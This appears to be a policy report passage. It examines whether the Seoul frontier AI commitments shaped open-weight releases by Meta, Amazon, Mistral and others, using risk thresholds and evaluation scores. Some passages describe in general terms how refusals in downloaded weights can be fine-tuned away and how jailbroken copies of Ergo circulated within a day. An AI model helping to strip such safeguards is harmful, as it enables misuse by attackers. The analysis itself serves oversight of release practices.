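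Such a record may well exist. The framework requires Meta to set out early in a model's development how it plans to deploy it, including whether the release will be open or closed. If Meta followed a similar practice in 2025, it has a document showing whether it ever meant to publish Muse Spark's weights. If Meta planned an open release and switched to a closed one after the model received a high risk rating, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the rating changed the decision. If Meta planned a closed release from the start, there was no open release for the threshold to block.

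Meta said it hoped to open future versions, which could support either account. The statement suggests that the company had not given up on openness for commercial reasons alone. But later versions are usually more capable, so a company worried about biological risk would be expected to say that it first needed better safeguards or a weaker model. Meta did not set that condition at launch.

The threshold was probably enough to stop an open release, and Meta's business interests may also have been enough. Safety could plausibly have been the deciding factor, and Wang's account is some evidence for this because it agrees with the detailed results in the report. But the public record does not show that Meta would probably have published the weights of a model it had rated "moderate or lower".

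### Would Meta have had the threshold without Seoul?

Meta would probably not have published a threshold in February 2025 if it had not signed the commitments. The timing of its first framework suggests that Meta was responding to the Seoul deadline. Zuckerberg's 2024 podcast remark shows that Meta was already willing to hold back a dangerous model, but a willingness to make exceptions is much looser than a written rule with named risk levels.

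However, Muse Spark reached a different threshold. Meta rated the model under the April 2026 framework, which changed the standard for "high" and the definition of the models it covered. The old framework applied to models that exceed the most advanced ones. Meta described Muse Spark as competitive with its rivals on most measures, so on a strict reading the old framework might not have covered it. Meta applied the new framework because it expected Muse Spark to exceed Meta's earlier models in the areas the framework covers.

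The new framework does not mention Seoul, and parts of it closely follow California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and Meta adopted the same figure and nearly the same words. Both texts provide for employees to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, and for giving the authorities summaries of the risks from models a developer uses internally. These matches are much closer than the shared definition of frontier AI in 2025, and they suggest that Meta revised its framework with the Californian law in mind.

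Even if Meta had not signed the Seoul commitments, it would very probably have published a threshold for catastrophic risk by the time Muse Spark launched. That threshold might have been weaker, because Meta would not have started from a document prompted by the Seoul deadline. The second version of that document kept the first version's three risk levels and focus on catastrophic outcomes, so some of the structure behind Muse Spark's "high" rating may date back to the May 2024 commitments.

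Signing was more likely to make a difference before the Californian law took effect. If tests showed warning signs during early training, as Wang said, they may have done so before then, in 2025. Meta's only published rule at the time was its 2025 framework, which said "Do not release" for a high-risk model. A record that Meta gave up an open release under that rule would be good evidence that signing had changed what happened to the weights. In explaining the decision publicly, Wang referred to high-risk areas and early training but attributed nothing to the Seoul commitments.

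## Meta's release of Muse Spark Open six months later

On 15 October 2026, six months after launching Muse Spark without its weights, Meta published the weights of a newer version as Muse Spark Open. Meta gave this version extra safety training because people would be able to download it. Meta therefore changed an open-weight release for safety, which OpenAI is not known to have done while it delayed gpt-oss. Whether a threshold forced the change is much less clear, because Meta said that the finished model met its framework's thresholds but did not say that an earlier version had failed them. The Seoul commitments probably had little to do with the change.

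Between April and October, Meta launched several Muse models and treated their weights differently.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them closed, but sold developers access |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Published them |
| 10 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Promised to publish them |
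| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Kept them closed, with no decision about later |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Kept them closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Published them |

### The July safety report

Muse Spark 1.1 was the first version that Meta offered widely to outside developers, who could connect it to their own software and tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) could not rule out that the model reached the "high" threshold before mitigations, both in chemistry and biology and in cybersecurity. The original Muse Spark had reached that level only in chemistry and biology.

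The table below compares some of Meta's results with those of GPT-5.5, a hosted OpenAI model. A higher score means a more capable model in the first five rows, and a lower score means a safer one in the last row.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Biological design tools | 39.2 | 55.2 | 67.4 |
| Evading screening (ABC Bench) | 54.1 | 63.2 | Not reported |
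| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Cybersecurity (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| Attacks that got past the model's refusals (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cybersecurity rating looks cautious. On two other tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, Muse Spark 1.1 scored below 1, while GPT-5.5 scored 14.8 and 26.0.

Meta concluded in its July report that its mitigations reduced the residual risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. Some of these mitigations, such as monitoring for persistent misuse, depended on Meta hosting the model, so the report did not justify publishing the weights.

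One result was encouraging for an open release. Meta ran the StrongREJECT test without any outside filters, so the fall from 25.2 to 0.5 came from the model itself. By July, Meta had a model that was much better at refusing dangerous requests, though the test only covered attempts to get past its refusals with clever prompts.

Meta also tested a "helpful-only" variant without refusal training. This roughly shows what people could do with the model after removing its refusals, but the April framework also called for training the model on the dangerous subject itself before an open release.

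### The August promise

On 10 August, a month after that report, Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its newest model. *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, a Chinese-language account by 鲍, mentions neither a release date nor a safety condition.

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer the same day. According to Hugging Face (2026), Glimmer has 30 billion weights, and Meta distilled it from Muse, using the larger model to train the smaller one. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change a model with few conditions. Glimmer was the first Muse model that anyone could download, and it came out four months after the original Muse Spark.

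Zuckerberg explained the policy in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few institutions to control. On this view, keeping the best models inside a few companies is itself dangerous, so publishing weights can also be a safety decision. This approach to risk is quite different from a threshold, which depends on what a particular model could help someone do.

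In the essay, 鲍 reports, Zuckerberg also complained that American developers face restrictions on training data that foreign ones avoid, and asked Washington to remove such obstacles instead of restricting foreign open models. Meta had business reasons too. It expected to spend up to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026 and needed to show investors results. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, pointed out that most of Meta's American rivals sold closed models, which left demand for open ones that Meta could fill.

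So by August Meta wanted to publish the weights of a leading Muse model. There was no evidence of this in April, when Meta had only expressed a hope about future versions.

Three weeks later, on 2 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 but had not decided whether to publish its weights. Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Wang called version 1.3 the biggest jump yet in performance and said it was ahead of any current Chinese model.

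In August, Meta promised to open its best model. It published the version 1.2 weights 66 days after promising them, but by then it had launched two better models and was keeping both closed.

### What Meta changed

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that the model had "additional safety post-training for that reason". Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model responds, including what it refuses to do. Meta said the results showed strong safeguards, but the announcement gives no safety scores.

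Meta is a little more specific in the model card, where it states that the extra training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Meta still recommends that developers add their own guardrails.

Because Muse Spark Open came out after version 1.3 but was weaker, some observers thought that the safety training had damaged a better model. Lambert considers it much more likely that Meta had made a safer edition of version 1.2, which scored one point lower than the original on a general index of AI ability. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) supports this. The small drop suggests that the extra training mostly changed what the model will do, leaving its abilities nearly intact. Meta could have removed some knowledge of biology without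 much effect on a general index, but it does not mention doing so.

The extra training deals with people who download the model and run it without filters, but it may do little about people who retrain it. According to PyTorch's announcement, Meta released the weights with support for fine-tuning in TorchTitan, a training tool. Such support is normal and useful for developers, but people can use the same tool to train the refusals away.

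Meta also attached a restrictive licence. According to Lambert, a company that earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta, and every user must accept an acceptable-use policy. The policy might give Meta grounds to sue a business, but it would hardly deter someone trying to make a weapon. Lambert expects Meta to enforce the licence only in egregious cases.

### What made the release possible

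In July, Meta relied partly on monitoring to reduce residual risk to the level its framework required. For an open release, it had to either find a substitute that would still work after people downloaded the weights or decide that the monitoring was unnecessary. The extra safety training is the only substitute it has named.

The model had probably not become less capable of causing harm. Version 1.2 was Meta's strongest model in August, a month after Meta had found that version 1.1 might be high-risk in two areas. Unless version 1.2 was unusually weak in biology and hacking, it would have received the same ratings before safeguards. Meta's announcement is consistent with this, since a model can meet "the thresholds our framework requires for release" while being high-risk before safeguards.

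The result may therefore depend on how Meta tested the safeguards. After the results in July, a good score would be no surprise if Meta tried to trick the model with prompts, but it would be far more impressive if Meta had first retrained the model as an attacker might. Meta promised in April to consider such attackers, but neither the announcement nor the passage Lambert quotes from the model card mentions retraining by an attacker.

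Meta may also have changed the rule. In July it was still applying the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but in October it assessed Muse Spark Open under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. A new name doesn't necessarily mean new thresholds, but when Meta last renamed its framework, in April, it also changed the standard for a high rating and softened the rule attached to it. Meta mentioned no change to the thresholds or the conditions for open release in its October announcement. This is only weak evidence that they stayed the same, because Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions often left out or blurred material changes. If Meta loosened the April conditions for open release, that could explain the decision even if the safeguards had not improved.

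Competitors had meanwhile published stronger models. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and near a third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, less than a month before Zuckerberg's promise. Under its framework, Meta could reasonably have argued that anyone seeking help with a weapon already had access to a stronger model.

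Meta's choice of version fits this argument well. It opened version 1.2, which trailed the best Chinese open models, and kept back version 1.3, which Wang had described as ahead of all of them. However, a company protecting a commercial lead would have made the same choice. Lambert's ranking also concerns general ability, and a model that ranks lower overall can still be better at biology. Meta did not use the argument in its announcement.

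The licence may also have influenced the release. In April, Meta had a good commercial reason to keep Muse Spark closed, because competitors could have built on it for free. Under the October licence, larger competitors must first reach an agreement with Meta, so Meta could publish the weights and still hope to earn money from them. European law is a less likely reason for the release, because its exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk.

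The extra training and the stronger Chinese models together seem the most likely explanation. Meta describes the training as its response to the risks of open weights, and the Chinese models made the remaining risk much easier to accept. But the change of framework is a serious alternative explanation, and the licence could explain why Meta wanted to publish at all.

### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

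Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October and described it as a frontier model. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) noted that day that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights. Wang answered that question three days later, when Meta released Muse Spark Open.

The published versions of Wang's answer differ slightly. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, paraphrases him as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. A Chinese translation in IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026) gives the reasons as safety and the frontier of capability. Neither version gives Wang's original English, but the Chinese word covers both safety and security, so he may have meant the risk of misuse, as in the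 May interviews about the original Muse Spark.

"Performance" is even harder to interpret. Wang may have meant that a more capable model is more dangerous, so both reasons would concern safety. Or Meta may have wanted to keep its best model for its own products. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google, so Meta finally had a model that could compete with theirs for customers.

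The rule Wang described looks more commercial than a threshold would. A threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas "most advanced" depends on what else Meta has built. When Meta launches a successor to Muse Wonder, the rule will no longer prevent Meta from publishing Wonder's weights, although Wonder will be as dangerous as before. Such a rule has a sensible safety reason, since waiting gives Meta time to learn how people misuse a new model and others time to prepare. But Wang did not describe it as a waiting period in either version of the remark.

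Zuckerberg's comments also make it harder to believe that Meta kept Muse Wonder closed purely for safety. About five weeks earlier, he had said on the *Sources* podcast that it was extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models and keep them to themselves, according to IT之家. By that standard, keeping Muse Wonder closed would add to the danger. He may have meant only companies with a large lead over everyone else, or he may disagree with Wang. Either way, Meta has not said that Muse Wonder crossed a threshold that would forbid an open release, so commercial advantage explains the decision at least as well as safety does.

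### Whether Meta delayed and modified the release

Meta clearly modified the release, making a separate edition of version 1.2 for download and giving safety as the reason. The case that the commitments led to this change would be stronger if Meta had said that the ordinary version failed its framework's conditions and that the extra training fixed the problem. A careful company might add such training even without a threshold, just to avoid blame for a model it could not take back.

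The delay is harder to establish. Meta has never published the weights of the original Muse Spark and released a successor instead, so it did not release the April model late. Meta also gave no release date in August, so it may have always expected to need the 66 days that followed. The extra training must have taken some of that time, but Meta also prepared the model to run on a pair of Apple desktop computers, and having seven companies ready to host it on the first day would have taken some planning.

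The October release of Muse Spark Open makes it more plausible that safety kept Meta from publishing the original Muse Spark's weights in April. The weakest point in that explanation was that Meta might never have wanted to publish them, but the release shows that the company's new strategy allowed for a large open model. However, the strategy may have changed between April and October, along with the licence and the competition.

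The release also makes the threshold look less firm. In April, Meta's conditions for publishing a high-risk model's weights came close to a ban. Six months later, Meta published a model that was probably at least as dangerous before safeguards. Either Meta had much better evidence that its safeguards worked than anyone had in April, or it had started to accept weaker evidence.

### What the evaluation results would need to show

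On the day of the release, Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta published the weights before the report meant to justify releasing them. Since Meta can't recall the weights, critics of the report can only influence the next release.

The most important result would be how Muse Spark Open performs after Meta deliberately trains it in biology and hacking. Meta would need to report how much data and computing power it used, because a safeguard that takes an expert team weeks to remove protects better than one a student can remove in an afternoon. OpenAI published results of this kind for gpt-oss on the day it released the weights. Without such results from Meta, nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguard would hinder a serious attacker.

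To show that a threshold changed the model, Meta would also have to give the results for version 1.2 before the extra training. If that version failed the conditions for an open release and the final one passed, the threshold very probably caused the change. If both passed, the extra training was a precaution. A failed test shortly after 10 August would suggest that the threshold also caused a delay. A pass before that date would mean that Zuckerberg had promised a model already cleared for release.

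If Meta relied on the argument about rival models, it would need to compare Muse Spark Open with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on dangerous tasks after training all three the same way. OpenAI did not train the rival models the same way when it compared them with gpt-oss.

Meta said in its April announcement of the framework that its safety reports would include "the rationale behind our deployment decisions". A report on Muse Spark Open would have to discuss the decision to publish the weights, because that is the deployment decision.

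Meta does not mention the Seoul commitments in its announcement of Muse Spark Open, or in the July report's risk summary and account of governance. It presents the assessments as applications of its own framework, which California law has required it to follow since January. The release is linked to Seoul through Meta's February 2025 framework, which the company has since rewritten once and renamed twice. So even clear evidence that a threshold shaped Muse Spark Open would be weak evidence about the effect of signing, unless that threshold came from the 2025 text.

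## Other signatories' releases of model weights

Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October 2026, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work, on 1 December. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments and both models have about a trillion parameters, but only Amazon had published a framework with thresholds that could have stopped its release.

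Amazon may have tested Ergo carefully and found it safe enough, or it may have ignored its thresholds. The release alone doesn't show which, and the same is true of releases by Google, NVIDIA and xAI, which also have frameworks. Mistral's release is easier to interpret, because it shows that a company could sign the commitments, publish no framework and still release a large model. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute have done the same.

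### Amazon's thresholds

Amazon links its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* to Seoul, calling the rules consistent with its endorsement of the "Korea Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work on responsible AI at Amazon, write that the company published the framework as part of the Paris summit, which was the deadline set in Seoul. Signing therefore probably gave Amazon a written threshold that it would otherwise have lacked in early 2025.

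Amazon promises not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds its thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". A model reaches a threshold if it could do one of the following:

- guide someone without expertise through reliably making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- enable a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them
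- replace human researchers and fully automate the development of AI models that pose severe risks

To cross Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, a model must also provide help beyond what other publicly available research or tools offer. These thresholds therefore rise as other companies publish stronger models. By the time Amazon released Ergo, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more capable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon could have argued that Ergo added little to what Kimi K3.1 Pro already offered, even if Ergo would have crossed the same threshold a year earlier.

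Amazon has applied the framework to models that it hosts. In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues reported an evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite in all three areas, following an earlier report on Nova Premier. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies explain how they manage AI risks, Amazon says it generally tests the maximum capabilities of its Nova models and adds safeguards before deploying any model that reaches a threshold.

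This is good evidence that the framework led to tests, but both accounts concern hosted models, where Amazon can rely on safeguards that downloaded models would lack.

### Did the thresholds affect Ergo?

Ergo is Amazon's first internally developed open-weight model, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), so there is no earlier release of this kind to compare it with. Amazon did become more open after signing, which would be surprising if the commitments had strongly discouraged open releases. But competition may have outweighed any discouragement, since American companies had been turning to Chinese open-weight models.

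Ergo seems most likely to approach a threshold in cybersecurity. Amazon shows it writing a complete chess game, with a computer opponent, from a 31-word prompt and no further help. A model that can carry out long programming tasks by itself has some of the skills needed to find and exploit software flaws. Ergo is less obviously suited to laboratory work because it can read only text. OpenAI counted the same limitation in gpt-oss's favour, although there are ordinary reasons for a programming model not to handle images.

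It is not yet clear whether Amazon ran its framework tests on Ergo. The model's card on Hugging Face is the natural place to look for the results, and how Amazon tested the model would matter as much as the score. If Amazon trained the refusals out of Ergo, did its best to make the model dangerous and still found it below every threshold, then Amazon complied with the framework without having to change the release.

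A result that depended on Ergo's refusals would be much less reassuring. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article in the German trade press, reported the day after the launch that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face. These versions may vary in quality, and removing a refusal doesn't give a model knowledge it never had. But if Ergo without its refusals was above a threshold, the refusals would have served as an "appropriate safeguard" for only about a day.

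Amazon's licence forbids people from deliberately bypassing the safeguards. That gives Amazon grounds to act against a business that does so, but it is little use against an anonymous attacker. The licence also has a commercial condition, which requires companies that sell access to hosted models to get a separate agreement if their total revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Amazon itself sells access to Ergo through its Bedrock cloud service.

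Ergo's size may be a bigger obstacle to misuse than its licence. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and, as KIberblick notes, needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's current data-centre chips, depending on the type. Hardly anyone can run it at home, but a criminal group could rent the hardware. Amazon had good reasons unrelated to safety for building a large model, so the size is not evidence that a threshold shaped the release.

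### Which law might have required a test

Even a thorough test of Ergo would not necessarily be a result of the Seoul commitments, because California and the European Union have both made rules for large models. Their reach depends partly on how much computing power a developer uses in training. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses at a time, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. On this estimate, it would pass the European figure of 10^25 operations after about 30 trillion tokens and the Californian figure of 10^26 after about 300 trillion.

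Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If Amazon used a similar amount for Ergo, the model is probably above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, but Ergo would have needed a great deal of it to reach the Californian threshold.

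So Senate Bill 53, which complicates the Muse Spark case, may not have applied to Ergo. European law is a stronger rival explanation. Amazon licenses Ergo to European users through a company in Luxembourg, and a model above the European line is presumed to carry systemic risk, which its provider must assess. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that the code of practice companies can use to show they have met this duty calls for a safety framework before a model goes on the market. An internal Amazon record citing one of the 2025 thresholds would still suggest that the Seoul commitments had an influence, but a record citing only European obligations would not.

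### Google, NVIDIA and xAI

Google has published the result of a severe-risk test for at least one of its open-weight Gemma models. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said it had tested whether people could misuse the model to create harmful substances, because the model performed better in science. Google judged the risk to be low.

The result is unsurprising, because the largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters and Google had designed the family to run on a single chip. Google keeps its much stronger Gemini models closed, and has an obvious commercial reason to do so, since it sells access to them. As long as it opens only small models, an open release is unlikely to reach its thresholds. Google also published its framework before the Seoul announcement, so even if a Gemma model failed its tests, the failure would be weak evidence about the effect of signing.

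xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, the same month as its final framework. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, described it as the company's best model of the previous year. Musk's stated approach is to open an older model once its successor is fully available. Like Meta's rule about its most advanced technology, this is not a danger threshold. xAI had already opened Grok-1 in March 2024, before it signed, so the practice of publishing weights can't be a product of the commitments, and signing did not end it.

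xAI's test of how often a model answers restricted questions is also poorly suited to open weights. If Grok 2.5 passed it, that would show only that the model refused as published.

Unlike the other three, NVIDIA, which publishes the Nemotron models, earns most of its money from chips, and free models that run well on them give people a reason to buy more. NVIDIA's framework requires an independent committee to review the highest-scoring models but sets no capability thresholds. NVIDIA could therefore publish a high-scoring Nemotron model without clearly breaking its own rules, as long as the committee had reviewed it.

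A low score for Nemotron, like one for Gemma, would be weak evidence that the framework mattered. Showing that it did would require evidence that NVIDIA changed something after a high score, such as the training data or the size of the model it published.

### Releases without a framework

METR's December 2025 index listed no published framework for Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, and Zhu's count suggests that they still had none in September 2026. All four have published weights since signing.

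| Signatory | Signed | A later open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 |
| Zhipu.ai (Z.ai) | May 2024 | GLM-5.3, 2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | MiniMax-M1, June 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | Falcon-H1, May 2025 |

The companies had promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit. They missed that deadline but kept releasing model weights, and every release in the table came after the summit. Signing did not by itself create a barrier to open-weight release, and the evidence from the eight companies does not support a firmer conclusion.

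These models may still have been assessed. Mistral may have given European regulators an unpublished framework. Zhipu.ai and MiniMax are subject to Chinese rules that date from August 2023, nine months before the Seoul commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. Assessors check, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A national standard from April 2025 adds detailed tests covering 31 categories of risk.

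Most of these tests concern what a model says to the public, so a model could pass them and still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese government has also examined this risk. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could use the models to produce complete attack code. This resembles the danger described in Amazon's cyber threshold, but the institute worked outside any company's framework, and a high-risk rating did not require the developer to withhold anything.

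In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework meant for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on public release, with suggested tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Zhipu.ai or MiniMax could have adopted it with modest effort, so the work involved is a weak explanation for why neither had published a framework by the end of that year. However, adopting one might have meant accepting limits on future releases.

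If Zhipu.ai or MiniMax did hold back a model, Chinese rules would be a more likely cause than the Seoul commitments, which the company had only partly carried out.

### Were these models behind the frontier?

The best defence of these releases is that the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and open-weight models rarely reach the frontier. This defence fits Ergo well. KIberblick reports that the Amazon executive Peter DeSantis conceded that Ergo does not match the best closed models. It also scores 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, an independent measure of general ability, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model, scores 47.

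Read literally, the Seoul commitments allow Amazon to publish Ergo without assessing it. The same reading exempts the Falcon models, which are far smaller, and probably Mistral Large 4. KIberblick notes that Amazon calls Ergo the strongest open model from an American company, but the Seoul text defines the frontier by the most advanced models of any kind.

The defence is weaker for the missing frameworks. The signatories promised to publish one by the Paris summit, with no exception for companies whose models were behind. Even a company with no frontier models could have published its thresholds and explained that none of its models came close to them, and a company that expected to catch up would have had reason to do so.

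A model's general ranking is also a poor guide to its particular dangers. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in early November, in the weekly newsletter *AI #193*, that GLM-5.3 had been able to compromise the Firefox web browser, a well-defended program with a very large number of users. GLM-5.3 was not the most advanced model at the time, so Z.ai could plausibly call it exempt, yet it could do something that several companies' thresholds are meant to catch. Whether it met Amazon's definition would depend on how much skill the person directing it needed.

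A company has to test a model in hacking or biology to show that it is behind the frontier there, so qualifying for the exemption requires some of the testing that the exemption would excuse. A company could reasonably skip the full assessment for a small model that does badly at everything, but a trillion-parameter model built for programming needs at least a preliminary test.

A more persuasive version of the defence is based on risk rather than the definition. If stronger models are already available to download, publishing a weaker one may add very little danger. This could well be true of Ergo, and if so, an uneventful release would be the right decision. But Amazon would need to test Ergo against those models on dangerous tasks to show that it adds little danger.

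### Releases that companies cut back

No outside tracker has reported that any of these eight companies cancelled, delayed or reduced an open-weight release because of a threshold, though the trackers don't look for such cases.

Google restricted access to Gemma once, in November 2025, when it removed the model from AI Studio, its website for developers. It did so after the American senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated a false accusation of a serious crime against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers asking factual questions. The complaint concerned defamation, which the framework's thresholds for severe risk don't cover. Google had also released the weights months earlier, so people who had downloaded Gemma could keep using it.

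## Comparison with companies that did not sign and with decisions before Seoul

OpenAI and Meta had both held back model weights for safety before they signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, and Meta withheld one version of Llama 2 in 2023. Since Seoul, they are the only signatories known to have withheld, delayed or altered an open-weight release and given safety as a reason. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, Chinese companies that did not sign, have published many strong models, but so have signatories such as Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai.

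If signing made companies more cautious, signatories should have become more cautious after May 2024, and the change should be larger than at companies that did not sign. The public record doesn't show this, though it is too limited to rule out a small effect.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

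OpenAI used the time to look for signs of harm. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. OpenAI also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy of the full model, so withholding OpenAI's version would have done little to prevent misuse.

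OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 for safety, ran tests and considered what was already available, six years before it did the same with gpt-oss. It had not published any threshold at the time of GPT-2. The GPT-2 delay lasted almost nine months, compared with 25 days for gpt-oss.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service. It gave a commercial reason, that sales would pay for research, and a safety reason, that misuse would be easier to stop on its own systems. It did not publish the weights of another general-purpose language model until gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore stopped publishing such weights about four years before it signed the commitments and resumed a little over a year afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if signing had discouraged open releases.

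### Meta before and after signing

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it published versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained a version with 34 billion, but Meta wrote in the accompanying paper that it was delaying that one because it had not had time to "sufficiently red team" it, meaning to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Meta never published that version. But five weeks after releasing Llama 2, it released Code Llama, a programming model of the same size built from Llama 2, so the public soon had a model of that size anyway.

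A month before it released Llama 2, Meta also announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, and withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Meta was already making exceptions for safety while publishing more weights than almost any other large American company.

These decisions are a slightly imperfect baseline. On 21 July 2023, three days after the Llama 2 release, Meta, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included testing models before release. Meta probably knew what it was about to promise when it released Llama 2. GPT-2 is the better comparison because OpenAI had made no such promise to any government in 2019.

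Meta's first big release after signing was Llama 3.1 405B, two months later, on 23 July 2024. Zuckerberg called it the first "frontier-level open source AI model", so Meta could hardly have argued that the commitments didn't cover it. Meta had not yet published a framework, and the deadline for one was more than six months away.

Meta did test the model for severe risks. Teams of people with low or moderate expertise spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. In a separate study, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking tasks with and without the model. Neither study found that the model helped significantly.

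Meta had already run similar tests before it signed. When it released the smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024, a month before the summit, it reported that outside experts had tested whether the models gave more help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than a web search did. It also said that a model with more than 400 billion parameters was still in training. Llama 3.1 is therefore evidence that Meta kept to a release plan and a testing practice it had before signing.

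### Releases since the Seoul summit

The table below lists the main models released since Seoul by companies that publish at least some of their weights. It leaves out minor versions and models available only as hosted services, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Date | Company and model | Signed? | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | Published |
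| December 2024 | DeepSeek, V3 | No | Published |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | No | Published |
| January 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Max | No | Kept closed, no safety reason known |
| March 2025 | Google, Gemma 3 | Yes | Published |
| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | Published |
| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth | Yes | Previewed, then held back, reportedly for poor performance |
| April 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen 3 | No | Published |
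| June 2025 | Baidu, Ernie 4.5 | No | Published |
| July 2025 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | No | Published |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes | Published after a delay for safety tests |
| August 2025 | xAI, Grok 2.5 | Yes | Published |
| September 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No | Kept closed, no safety reason known |
| February 2026 | MiniMax, M2.5 | Yes | Published |
| February 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 | No | Published |
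| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Kept closed; Meta cited biological risk five weeks later |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, V4-Pro | No | Published |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | No | Published |
| By September 2026 | Zhipu.ai, GLM-5.3 | Yes | Published |
| October 2026 | Meta, Muse Wonder | Yes | Kept closed for security and performance |
| October 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark Open | Yes | Published with extra safety training |
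| October 2026 | Mistral AI, Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Published |
| November 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | No | Published |
| November 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | No | Kept closed, no reason reported |
| December 2026 | Amazon, Ergo | Yes | Published |

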